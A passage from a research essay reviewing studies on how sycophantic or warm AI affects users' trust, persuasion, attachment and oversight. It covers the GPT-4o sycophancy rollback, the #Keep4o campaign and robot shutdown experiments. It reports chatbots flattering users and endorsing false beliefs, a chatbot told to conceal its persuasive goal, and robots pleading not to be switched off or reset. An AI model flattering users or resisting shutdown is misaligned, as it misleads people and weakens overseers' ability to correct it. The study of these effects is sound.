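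Even the least sycophantic model in the study endorsed people far more often than humans did. This is some of the best support for the second premise, that AI can exceed human levels of a social cue, because the researchers measured the same cue in both. But strangers on Reddit may be harsher than friends, so the gap between a chatbot and a loyal friend could be much smaller.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects and found that a single sycophantic reply made people less willing to apologise. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, report that the same work found sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own side of a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite it as evidence that people trust and prefer sycophantic replies even when those replies affect their judgement. Other studies they cite found that sycophantic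 conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and that sycophantic help on a technical task made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions.

The usual measures of reliance count how often people change their minds to match the AI's answer, so they would miss much of this. Someone who already thinks they were right in an argument may be less likely to apologize after a chatbot agrees and makes them surer, but these measures would record no influence because the person's answer hasn't changed.

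Naveed and Fain compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In a test of common falsehoods where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In a separate test, the default version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, so users of an ordinary assistant already get a lot of agreement.

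The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions and another 198 use one for feedback on their emails. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the default on any of these measures, which again suggests a limit to what exaggerated agreement can add.

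Participants thus trusted the version that was most accurate under pressure less than the default, though well-calibrated users would have trusted it more. They could not see the test scores, and policy questions don't have an answer key, so they were presumably reacting to the disagreement or the tone. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were, although people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the default.

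### Three weeks of agreement

These experiments tested agreement over one or a few conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some were given no AI, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. All three AIs had the same instructions about tone, so the study separates the effect of agreement from that of friendliness.

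People with the agreeable AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. Their sense of being understood also grew over the three weeks, while the other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. Intention to act is the study's closest measure of reliance, and agreement raised it, whereas emojis and greetings had not. This may be because people find it easy to take advice that endorses what they already wanted to do. The researchers did not check whether the advice was good.

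The study also compares AI with people the participants knew, which most of the experiments on comfort did not do. Participants with the neutral AI felt less understood by it than by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points for participants with the agreeable AI, who were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Three weeks of agreement therefore brought the AI almost level with close relationships, but the third premise requires AI to surpass them.

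The agreeable AI nevertheless did some harm. People who used it were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. In a further study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the agreeable AI turned people against their friends. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to it did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured other things, such as willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but a flattering reply evidently doesn't distort every judgement about a quarrel.

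In another study, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. Many people apparently choose agreement for comfort and don't mistake it for accuracy. Even so, a company that trains its models on such choices will make them more agreeable.

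### More wrong answers from the same trust

A warmer model can mislead users more often even if they trust it no more than before. Suppose a user follows 60 of every 100 answers and can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. That rate is close to the share of the budget's initial supporters who rejected it after talking to the AI in Yazan's experiment. If the model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, the user follows 12 wrong answers. If the developer then makes the model warmer and errors rise by the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature*, to 27.4 in 100, the same user follows about 16.5 wrong answers.

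The table does the same for the other situations they tested. The extra errors are how many more the warm models made than the originals in the same situation, so the results don't depend on the starting figure of 20.

| What the user writes | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Extra wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| A question with signs of sadness | 11.9 | 7.1 |
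| A question with a false belief | 11.0 | 6.6 |
| A question with an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 | 7.3 |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, since people are likely to accept more than 60% of the answers that confirm what they already believe.

If the user had trusted the model to be right 80% of the time, that trust was exactly right before the change and is 7.4 points too high afterwards. A questionnaire given before and after would show no change in trust. The signal detection measures would show no change either, because they describe only how the user responds to right and wrong answers. The selective user from the earlier example, who follows 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, would keep the same sensitivity and criterion. But out of 100 answers, this user would now follow about 5.5 wrong ones instead of 4, and about 69 correct ones instead of 76.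 These figures assume the new errors are as easy to spot as the old ones, which may be optimistic if the new errors come with reassurance.

Warmth could also raise trust and lower accuracy at the same time. Suppose it led the first user to follow 70 answers in 100 instead of 60. This increase is invented, and Yazan's experiment found no such effect, but agreement or a closer relationship might produce one. The user would then follow 19.2 wrong answers, 7.2 more than at the start. Of those 7.2, the lower accuracy alone accounts for 4.5 and the greater trust alone for 2. The remaining 0.7 arise because the user follows more answers from a less accurate model. If the user then learned to ignore the warmth and went back to following 60 answers, the 4.5 would remain. To avoid those, the user would have to notice that the model had become less accurate.

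## Whether users can correct their own trust

The fifth premise of the argument is that users cannot correct for their response to an AI's social cues, even when they know about it. Barrett, who extended the idea of supernormal stimuli to people, is more hopeful. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), she calls recognising such a stimulus "the most important step". In *The Scientist*, she adds that people, unlike Tinbergen's birds, have a giant brain they can use to override instincts that lead them astray.

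This is more convincing about food than about trust. Someone who recognises a doughnut as an exaggerated cue knows to eat fewer doughnuts, but someone who realises that a chatbot's friendliness may have coloured their view of its tax advice doesn't know by how much, or whether this particular answer is wrong. They could discount everything the chatbot tells them, but then they would lose good advice along with bad. In signal detection terms, recognising the cue may make users stricter about what they accept (their criterion), but they need evidence about the answers themselves to get better at telling good advice from bad (their sensitivity).

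### Labelling the AI

The simplest remedy is to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do this. The hope is that people will then think more critically about what they read. An AI label makes a kind reply less comforting, but it seems to have much less effect on how persuasive an argument is.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label,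 the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, give or take about 1.8. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

Labels do no better in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot promoting a policy for a campaign. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. Participants probably learned little from the label, since 98% to 99% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

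Some studies find that people judge arguments more harshly when they think AI was involved. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which participants rated arguments as less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. But in another experiment it describes, learning that advice came from AI made people see the source as less competent but didn't change their intention to use the advice.

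### Why people argue less with a machine

Labeling an AI as an AI might even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant thought, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

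Tomaino attributes the AI's advantage to people seeing little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded. Arguing back protects an opinion because each rebuttal makes a person think of another reason for it. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. According to Tomaino, the AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer. This fits the result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants only read a message.

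Other evidence is mixed. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to a written message against their views when they thought AI had produced it. Being receptive doesn't mean they changed their minds, but it suggests that people may lower their guard even when they can't reply. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether people thought it was a machine or a person. Arguing back may matter less when the dispute is about facts and the AI can offer evidence.

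If Tomaino is right, people yield to the AI because they don't treat it as a social partner. This is almost the opposite of the supernormal hypothesis, and it suggests that people might resist a more humanlike AI more, as they did in the Georgia Tech experiments.

People who defend their first opinion will resist good arguments as well as bad ones, so arguing back isn't in itself a sign of good judgement. Arguing more makes people harder to persuade, but not necessarily better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

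### Warnings about what the AI is trying to do

People resist an AI's persuasion much better when told its purpose than when told only that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. The chatbot moved this group by 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. People in this group reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller shift.

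A general warning can have a similar effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants as well which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

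These results count against the strongest version of the fifth premise, because a warning of a few sentences removed about half of the effect. They don't show whether the warned participants judged the arguments any better, because the questions were political and had no agreed correct answers, and neither experiment compared honest with misleading persuasion. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI and take this as a sign that the warning was at least somewhat targeted. But a person can keep the same overall opinion of AI and still discount its true claims as heavily as its false ones. The same warning before an honest conversation about a conspiracy theory might halve the benefit, which Orchinik and Rand leave to future work.

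Disclosing a chatbot's purpose could still help users decide which chatbots to trust. If only chatbots with a persuasive goal carried a disclosure, people could be wary of those and trust the others as before, whereas a general warning on every chatbot would not help them choose. This depends on operators being honest about a chatbot's purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

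Warnings have helped shoppers less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a chatbot promoted a random fifth of the books in a catalogue, and 61.2% of participants chose a promoted book. Another group was warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, but 55.5% still chose one, and the difference could be due to chance. Shoppers who haven't picked a book yet have no position to defend, which may be why the warning didn't help. They also had little reason to think a promoted book would be worse.

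It is unclear how this would apply to a warm AI companion. Its developer may have given it no persuasive instructions to disclose, and its warmth may come from training on people's preferences. In that case, a warning would have to describe the effect of the warmth itself.

### Checking with a search engine at hand

Users who can't judge an answer by reading it can look it up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested how well this works by asking 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A warm or neutral chatbot suggested an answer to each question, three of them right and three wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

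Whether people checked depended on the person and hardly at all on the question. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none, so nearly three quarters of them did the same thing every time. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Many seem to have thought they were more selective than this. From participants' own explanations, the researchers classed 115 as people who checked only under certain conditions, but only 54 visited ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. (Some of the rest may have varied in how they used other AI tools.)

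Visiting ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate either, but Yazan and colleagues had deliberately written most of the questions so that online sources would conflict. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they chose the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake. Searching would probably help more with ordinary questions. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which web search reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy, although people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

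The table shows which factors were associated with agreeing with the chatbot, as odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients. A ratio of 2 means the odds of agreeing were twice as high. The ratios in the last three rows are for people or questions one standard deviation apart.

| Factor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 1.9 (could be chance) | 2.1 |
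| More trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Question seems harder for a chatbot | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| More knowledge of AI terms | 0.9 (could be chance) | 0.9 (could be chance) |

Yazan and colleagues found that warmth increased agreement by nearly as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They stress that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the estimated effect for right answers only just missed significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to agree in general, which is a looser criterion. The results don't show that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

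When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were much less likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

People who trusted chatbots more were also less likely to consult outside sources. The researchers measured trust after the task, so consulting sources may partly explain the difference in trust. Someone who checked six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report less trust.

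### Whether knowing about AI helps

Yazan and colleagues measured literacy by asking participants how familiar they were with terms such as "token" and "hallucination". People with higher scores were not detectably more likely to check the chatbot's answers, or less likely to accept a wrong one. Yet when the chatbot was wrong, they chose the right answer more often. Each question had two other wrong options, so literacy may have helped people find the right answer once they had rejected the chatbot's. That would not help someone who never doubts the chatbot.

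Regular chatbot users scored higher on literacy (r = 0.41), but they also trusted chatbots more (r = 0.33), so familiarity can bring both knowledge and trust. Orchinik and Rand also call their warning a literacy intervention, but it gave people a specific reason to doubt the conversation they were about to have and taught no vocabulary. Knowing such a reason may be more useful than knowing the vocabulary.

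### Hedges, explanations and pauses

Another remedy is to have the AI indicate when it is unsure. This can help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if the AI hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and hedges on 25 of them in total. A user follows 90% of the confident answers and half of the hedged ones.

| Which answers the model hedges on | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) |
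|---|---|---|
| 20 right and 5 wrong | 64 | 16 |
| 10 right and 15 wrong | 68 | 12 |

In both cases the user follows 80 answers and treats hedges the same way. In the first, the hedges are unrelated to the errors, so the user follows right and wrong answers at the same rate. In the second, the user does better only because the hedges are related to the errors. If a developer adds "I may be mistaken" to every reply, the hedge can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

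Explanations can fail because they come from the same kind of system as the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers, some of which contained known errors, using the full source document, relevant passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages let people work faster than the full document did, with comparable quality, which helps when there are many answers to check. The explanations also sped people up, but led them to rely too much on the AI and made them less accurate.

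Questioning the chatbot has the same weakness. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to test a language model's suggestions by challenging it. The harder they pushed, the more strongly the model defended its original answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, users who relied too much on the AI sometimes hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, then adopted its answer anyway.

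A forced pause gives people time to think but no new evidence. Yazan's participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on from each question, then state which answer the chatbot had given, and they still relied on it too much. Since everyone had to wait, the experiment can't show whether the delay reduced overreliance a little.

Asking people to commit to their own answer first might do more, because they would then have a position to defend. But this would help only when their first answer was right. The people in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis already resisted the AI too much, so more resistance would have made them less accurate.

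### Why feedback is often missing

People usually learn how far to trust something by seeing how often it fails. To do this with a chatbot, they need to learn the correct answers, but nobody supplies those outside the laboratory, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

Even a conscientious user would be slow to learn how often an assistant is wrong. Someone who checks 20 answers from an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. Noticing a change is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 27.4%, the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training, a user would have to check about 500 answers before the change and another 500 after it. A company that tests its models can easily check that many answers, but ordinary users won't.

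Successful persuasion is also hard for users to detect, even afterward. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly steered noticed any bias. The researchers later revealed which books it had been promoting and let participants choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. Most of them may have liked the book, but they could not compare it with the one they would have chosen on their own, so the experience could teach them little about the chatbot's advice.

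People who use AI for comfort get plenty of feedback, but it can mislead them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could feel the brief lift in mood after a friendly conversation, but they would have needed a comparison group to learn that it brought no lasting benefit. Similarly, someone who decides not to apologise after a flattering reply feels relief at once but never sees how the apology would have gone.

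A person who wants a chatbot to make them feel better for ten minutes, and finds that it does, has judged it correctly, but they make a mistake if they take the good feeling as evidence that its advice is sound.

### Experience and habituation

Tom Stafford thinks experience will correct much of this. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that if models start to spread made-up facts, people will trust them less, rather than keep trusting them as reliability collapses. This is plausible for large failures, which other people will notice and talk about even if a given user doesn't. It is less plausible for an extra seven errors in a hundred, especially since people in persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims.

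Programmers should be the users best able to learn from experience how far to trust AI, because bad code often fails to run. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, most said they would not put AI-written code into production without human review, and engineers at every level of experience reported some caution. Many still relied heavily on the tools, and some said that if they lost access they would put off work until it returned. It seems that an experienced user can check AI output carefully and still depend heavily on it.

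A warning that halves persuasion the first time may do little after many repetitions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people could get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly, and their experiment, like Orchinik and Rand's, covered only one conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which proposes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, cites research on why people stop noticing computer security warnings.

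People get used to charm too, as the sociable models' shrinking lead in Kirk and colleagues' trial showed. So the warning's effect and part of the appeal it warns against could both weaken over time, and it isn't known which would fade faster. Researchers could find out by giving people a warm or plain assistant for a month, telling half of each group that friendly models may make more mistakes, and planting the same errors in every version. If the warned users learned to reject more of the warm assistant's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, Barrett's optimism would be justified.

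## What happens to oversight when users are attached to the system

A warning about a chatbot helps only people who are willing to act on it. Someone may know which mistakes a system makes but still not want anyone to change it or take it away. If oversight relies on such people to report the system's faults, rate its answers or help decide its future, it could fail even though everyone has the facts.

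### What affective capture is

Affective capture, in which a user defends, keeps or obeys a system whatever the evidence, needs a more exact definition. A captured user meets three conditions:

- The user has an emotional attachment to the system.
- Evidence of faults in the system, even serious ones, does not change what the user does about it.
- The attachment is the reason. Without it, the same evidence would change what the user does.

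The second condition concerns actions, so a captured user may fully understand the system's faults. The signal detection measures of advice would identify a user who follows every suggestion the system makes, but would miss one who rejects every wrong answer and still fights to keep the system.

Suppose 10% of unattached users would stop using an assistant over a minor fault and 80% would stop over a dangerous one. If 5% of attached users would stop over the minor fault and 60% over the dangerous one, they would be more lenient but still responsive to evidence. If only 6% would stop over the dangerous fault, the evidence would hardly matter to them, and most would probably be captured.

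Other states can produce the same behaviour, but different things would change it.

| State | Why the user stays with the system | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | A mistaken belief that it is reliable | Seeing its errors |
| Dependence | A need that it meets | Another way to meet the need |
| Ordinary loyalty | Goodwill from past experience | A serious enough fault |
| Affective capture | Attachment | A weakening of the attachment |

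*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also separates attachment from dependence. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It gives "I don't know who I am without you" as an example of severe attachment and "I can't get through my day without you" as an example of severe dependence. One person could say both, but a good substitute for the chatbot would help only with the dependence.

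A user who knows that a companion gets facts wrong and keeps it anyway doesn't overtrust it, and may not be captured either. Someone who wants company in the evening has little reason to give up a companion because it gets dates wrong. Capture would be a more likely explanation if the companion repeatedly told them to stop taking their medicine, and they kept it and refused an update that would fix the problem.

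A user who is fond of an assistant is not captured by it if they check its work and act on the errors they find. Someone who finds serious errors every week and never does anything about them checks only out of habit.

Users who campaign against a system's withdrawal for good reasons are the hardest to classify, because nobody could tell them apart from users driven by attachment on the basis of a single post. A novelist might protest because the replacement writes worse dialogue, and would stop if the replacement improved. A user driven by attachment could make the same complaint, then find a new one once the dialogue was fixed.

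### How attachment looks from the inside

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. Some of the writers described feeling guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew their companion was an AI. Obligation matters for oversight because someone who feels they owe a system loyalty may hesitate to report or delete it.

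Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for signs of addiction in posts from seven Reddit communities and compared the roles people gave their AI companions. Posts about romantic partners often described using the AI to change one's mood (38%). Posts about AI coaches and guardians more often described disruption to the rest of life (25% and 19%). So a system may disrupt someone's life without any romance, which looks more like dependence than capture. The study also reports "strong attachment" to romantic partners in 15% of cases, but its attachment category covers use that escalates over time, not an emotional bond.

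Both studies rely on what people chose to write about themselves, and both used language models to interpret it. Namvarpour and colleagues didn't know the writers' ages, so they had a model infer them from clues such as mentions of school. People who post about guilt or about failing to quit have noticed a problem, so these communities may under-represent users who are attached to the system and content with that.

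The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied avoid part of this difficulty, because the users were talking to the AI, not describing it to others. In cases of severe attachment, users gave the AI a name and anniversary dates, and some kept files to preserve its identity between sessions. In over half of these cases, users said explicitly that the relationship was real and not roleplay.

### Reporting faults

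Attachment could keep users from reporting faults. They might overlook an error, excuse it, or recognise it and say nothing because a report could lead the developer to change the system they love. Langer and colleagues call this silence response bias.

User reporting worked fairly well in its best-known recent test. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many users complained, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model even supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night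 and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The complaints count against any claim that a flattering system stops its users from objecting. But nobody sorted them by how attached the users were, and most may have come from people who had no bond with the model. The change was also sudden and obvious. Users would have had less contrast to notice if the model had become flattering gradually.

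Attached users may notice some changes before anyone else because they know the system well. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 8% of those clear enough to classify were mainly about changes to the model while it was still in service. In September 2025, OpenAI publicly confirmed one such change, that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

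Attached users compare a changed system with the version they are attached to. They would probably report a loss of warmth as a fault even if it came from a fix, such as training the model to contradict them when they are wrong. They have less reason to complain when the model becomes a little more affectionate and a little less accurate. Their reports are therefore good evidence that the system has changed, but weaker evidence that it has become worse.

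Some harm goes unreported because users don't recognise it. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one conversation in 2,000 that a user had adopted a false belief after the AI endorsed it. Some of these users went on to send confrontational messages or end relationships. Most expressed continued belief and no regret. Users can overtrust an AI in this way without feeling any affection for it.

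Attachment may make harm more likely. Among conversations that had at least a moderate potential to mislead users or displace their judgement, signs of actual harm were more common when the user seemed more attached. This is only a correlation, and the same language model judged both the attachment and the harm from the same text.

### Rating answers

Users also oversee a system when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since developers can use those ratings in training. An attached user might rate an answer highly because of who seems to be giving it, or because it sounds the way the system usually does.

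OpenAI's account of the April update describes how ratings can mislead a developer. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

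Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested they liked it. It also did well on the standard automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

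Users' approval was therefore used twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. If people like being flattered, the second use can't catch an error that the first introduced. The testers were useful because they judged the model differently. The episode doesn't show that attachment caused the problem, since people can enjoy flattery from a system they have just started using.

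Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar problem in more than half a million conversations that Claude users had rated. They flagged conversations in which the user could end up with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these.

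The pattern changed for some conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Ratings were still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't really theirs. Many users in the second group expressed regret. Some, for example, had sent a message the AI drafted and then felt it "wasn't me". So users give lower ratings if they recognise the harm before they rate the conversation, but users who never find out will keep approving.

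These ratings don't necessarily make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and used it to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into disempowering the user. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' tastes.

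Severe attachment was rare in Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 300. One objection is therefore that too few users are severely attached for their ratings to matter much. The rate is probably higher on companion apps, since people use Claude largely for work.

A small group of attached users can decide a close comparison between models if they rate more often than other users. Suppose a developer compares an accurate version of a model with a warmer, less accurate one. Of every 100 users, 95 are unattached, and 55% of them prefer the accurate version. The other five are attached, and 90% of their ratings favour the warmer one. If everyone rates once, the accurate version wins with 53% of the ratings. If the attached users rate four times as often because they use the system more, the warmer version wins with 53%. These numbers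 are invented, and the accurate version would still win if it had a large enough majority among unattached users, but developers often choose between versions that are almost equally popular.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attachment could most directly bias decisions about a system's future, because an attached user doesn't want to lose it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. It announced a second withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February.

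OpenAI (2026) explained in its notice that some users had needed more time to move creative work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since made newer models friendlier and more adjustable, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The protest thus delayed the model's retirement by about six months and influenced its replacements.

Some observers see the campaign as something close to capture. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting it as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss", and cites a researcher who saw the attachment itself as a safety concern. Some posts fit that reading. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) quotes a user who wrote of the companion they had named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

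But many people gave other reasons. Wu found 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o and sorted the reasons as follows, with up to two per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
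| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11% |

Lai's smaller study covers 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work, and only 6% did both. One user who relied on it for work called its loss a huge blow to their creative business.

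Being forced to switch may have angered people as much as losing the old system did. Among 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Expressions of grief were no more common in those posts. This fits reactance, the well-known tendency to want an option more once someone takes it away. However, 31 posts is a very small sample, and calling a change "forced" is already close to complaining about rights.

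These figures make it unreasonable to dismiss the whole campaign as capture. A person who pays for a tool, builds their work around it and loses it with little or no notice has a fair complaint, even if they are also fond of it. Some emotional reasons are sound too, since a companion that comforts someone is valuable to them.

Neither study can establish how many campaigners were captured, because posts show the reasons people gave but not what would have changed their minds. To find out, researchers would have to show campaigners evidence of faults ranging from trivial to dangerous and see whether their support for keeping the model fell as the faults got worse. The campaign also wasn't a clean test of resistance to a safety decision. According to Wu, OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but gave no safety reason in its retirement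 notice.

The campaigners were also a small part of the user base. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, and those Lai studied came from 381. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. 0.1% of that would be 800,000 people, although fewer people use ChatGPT on any given day. The first withdrawal shows that a vocal minority can sometimes reverse a company's decision within days.

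Users can also try to get around a decision they can't reverse. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people started building their own versions of the model before its second withdrawal. OpenAI also continued to offer an older version to programmers, so removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not end its use. If a company had to withdraw a model because it was dangerous, determined users might look for similar ways to keep using it.

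### Switching off a robot that objects

Experiments with robots test more directly whether people will switch a system off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes planning a week's activities and answering questions about their preferences with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With half of them, the robot said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

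Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

The robot's charm made much less difference than its plea. People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. Those who did switch it off hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly objected, averaging 14 seconds, compared with 6 for the sociable one. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had been agreeable and clever in a game, so charm may delay people's decision to switch a robot off without preventing it.

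Ten minutes is too short for much attachment to form. The participants had no reason to switch the robot off and lost nothing by sparing it, so the 13 who left it on did not ignore any evidence and do not meet the definition of capture.

In a newer study, *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) asked 519 people to imagine owning a home robot with a manufacturing defect. The defect might cause only minor errors or might endanger the household, and the maker wanted them to reset the robot, which would erase its memories. The robot begged them not to, appealing to their shared history. Participants rated how willing they would be to reset it, from 0 to 10.

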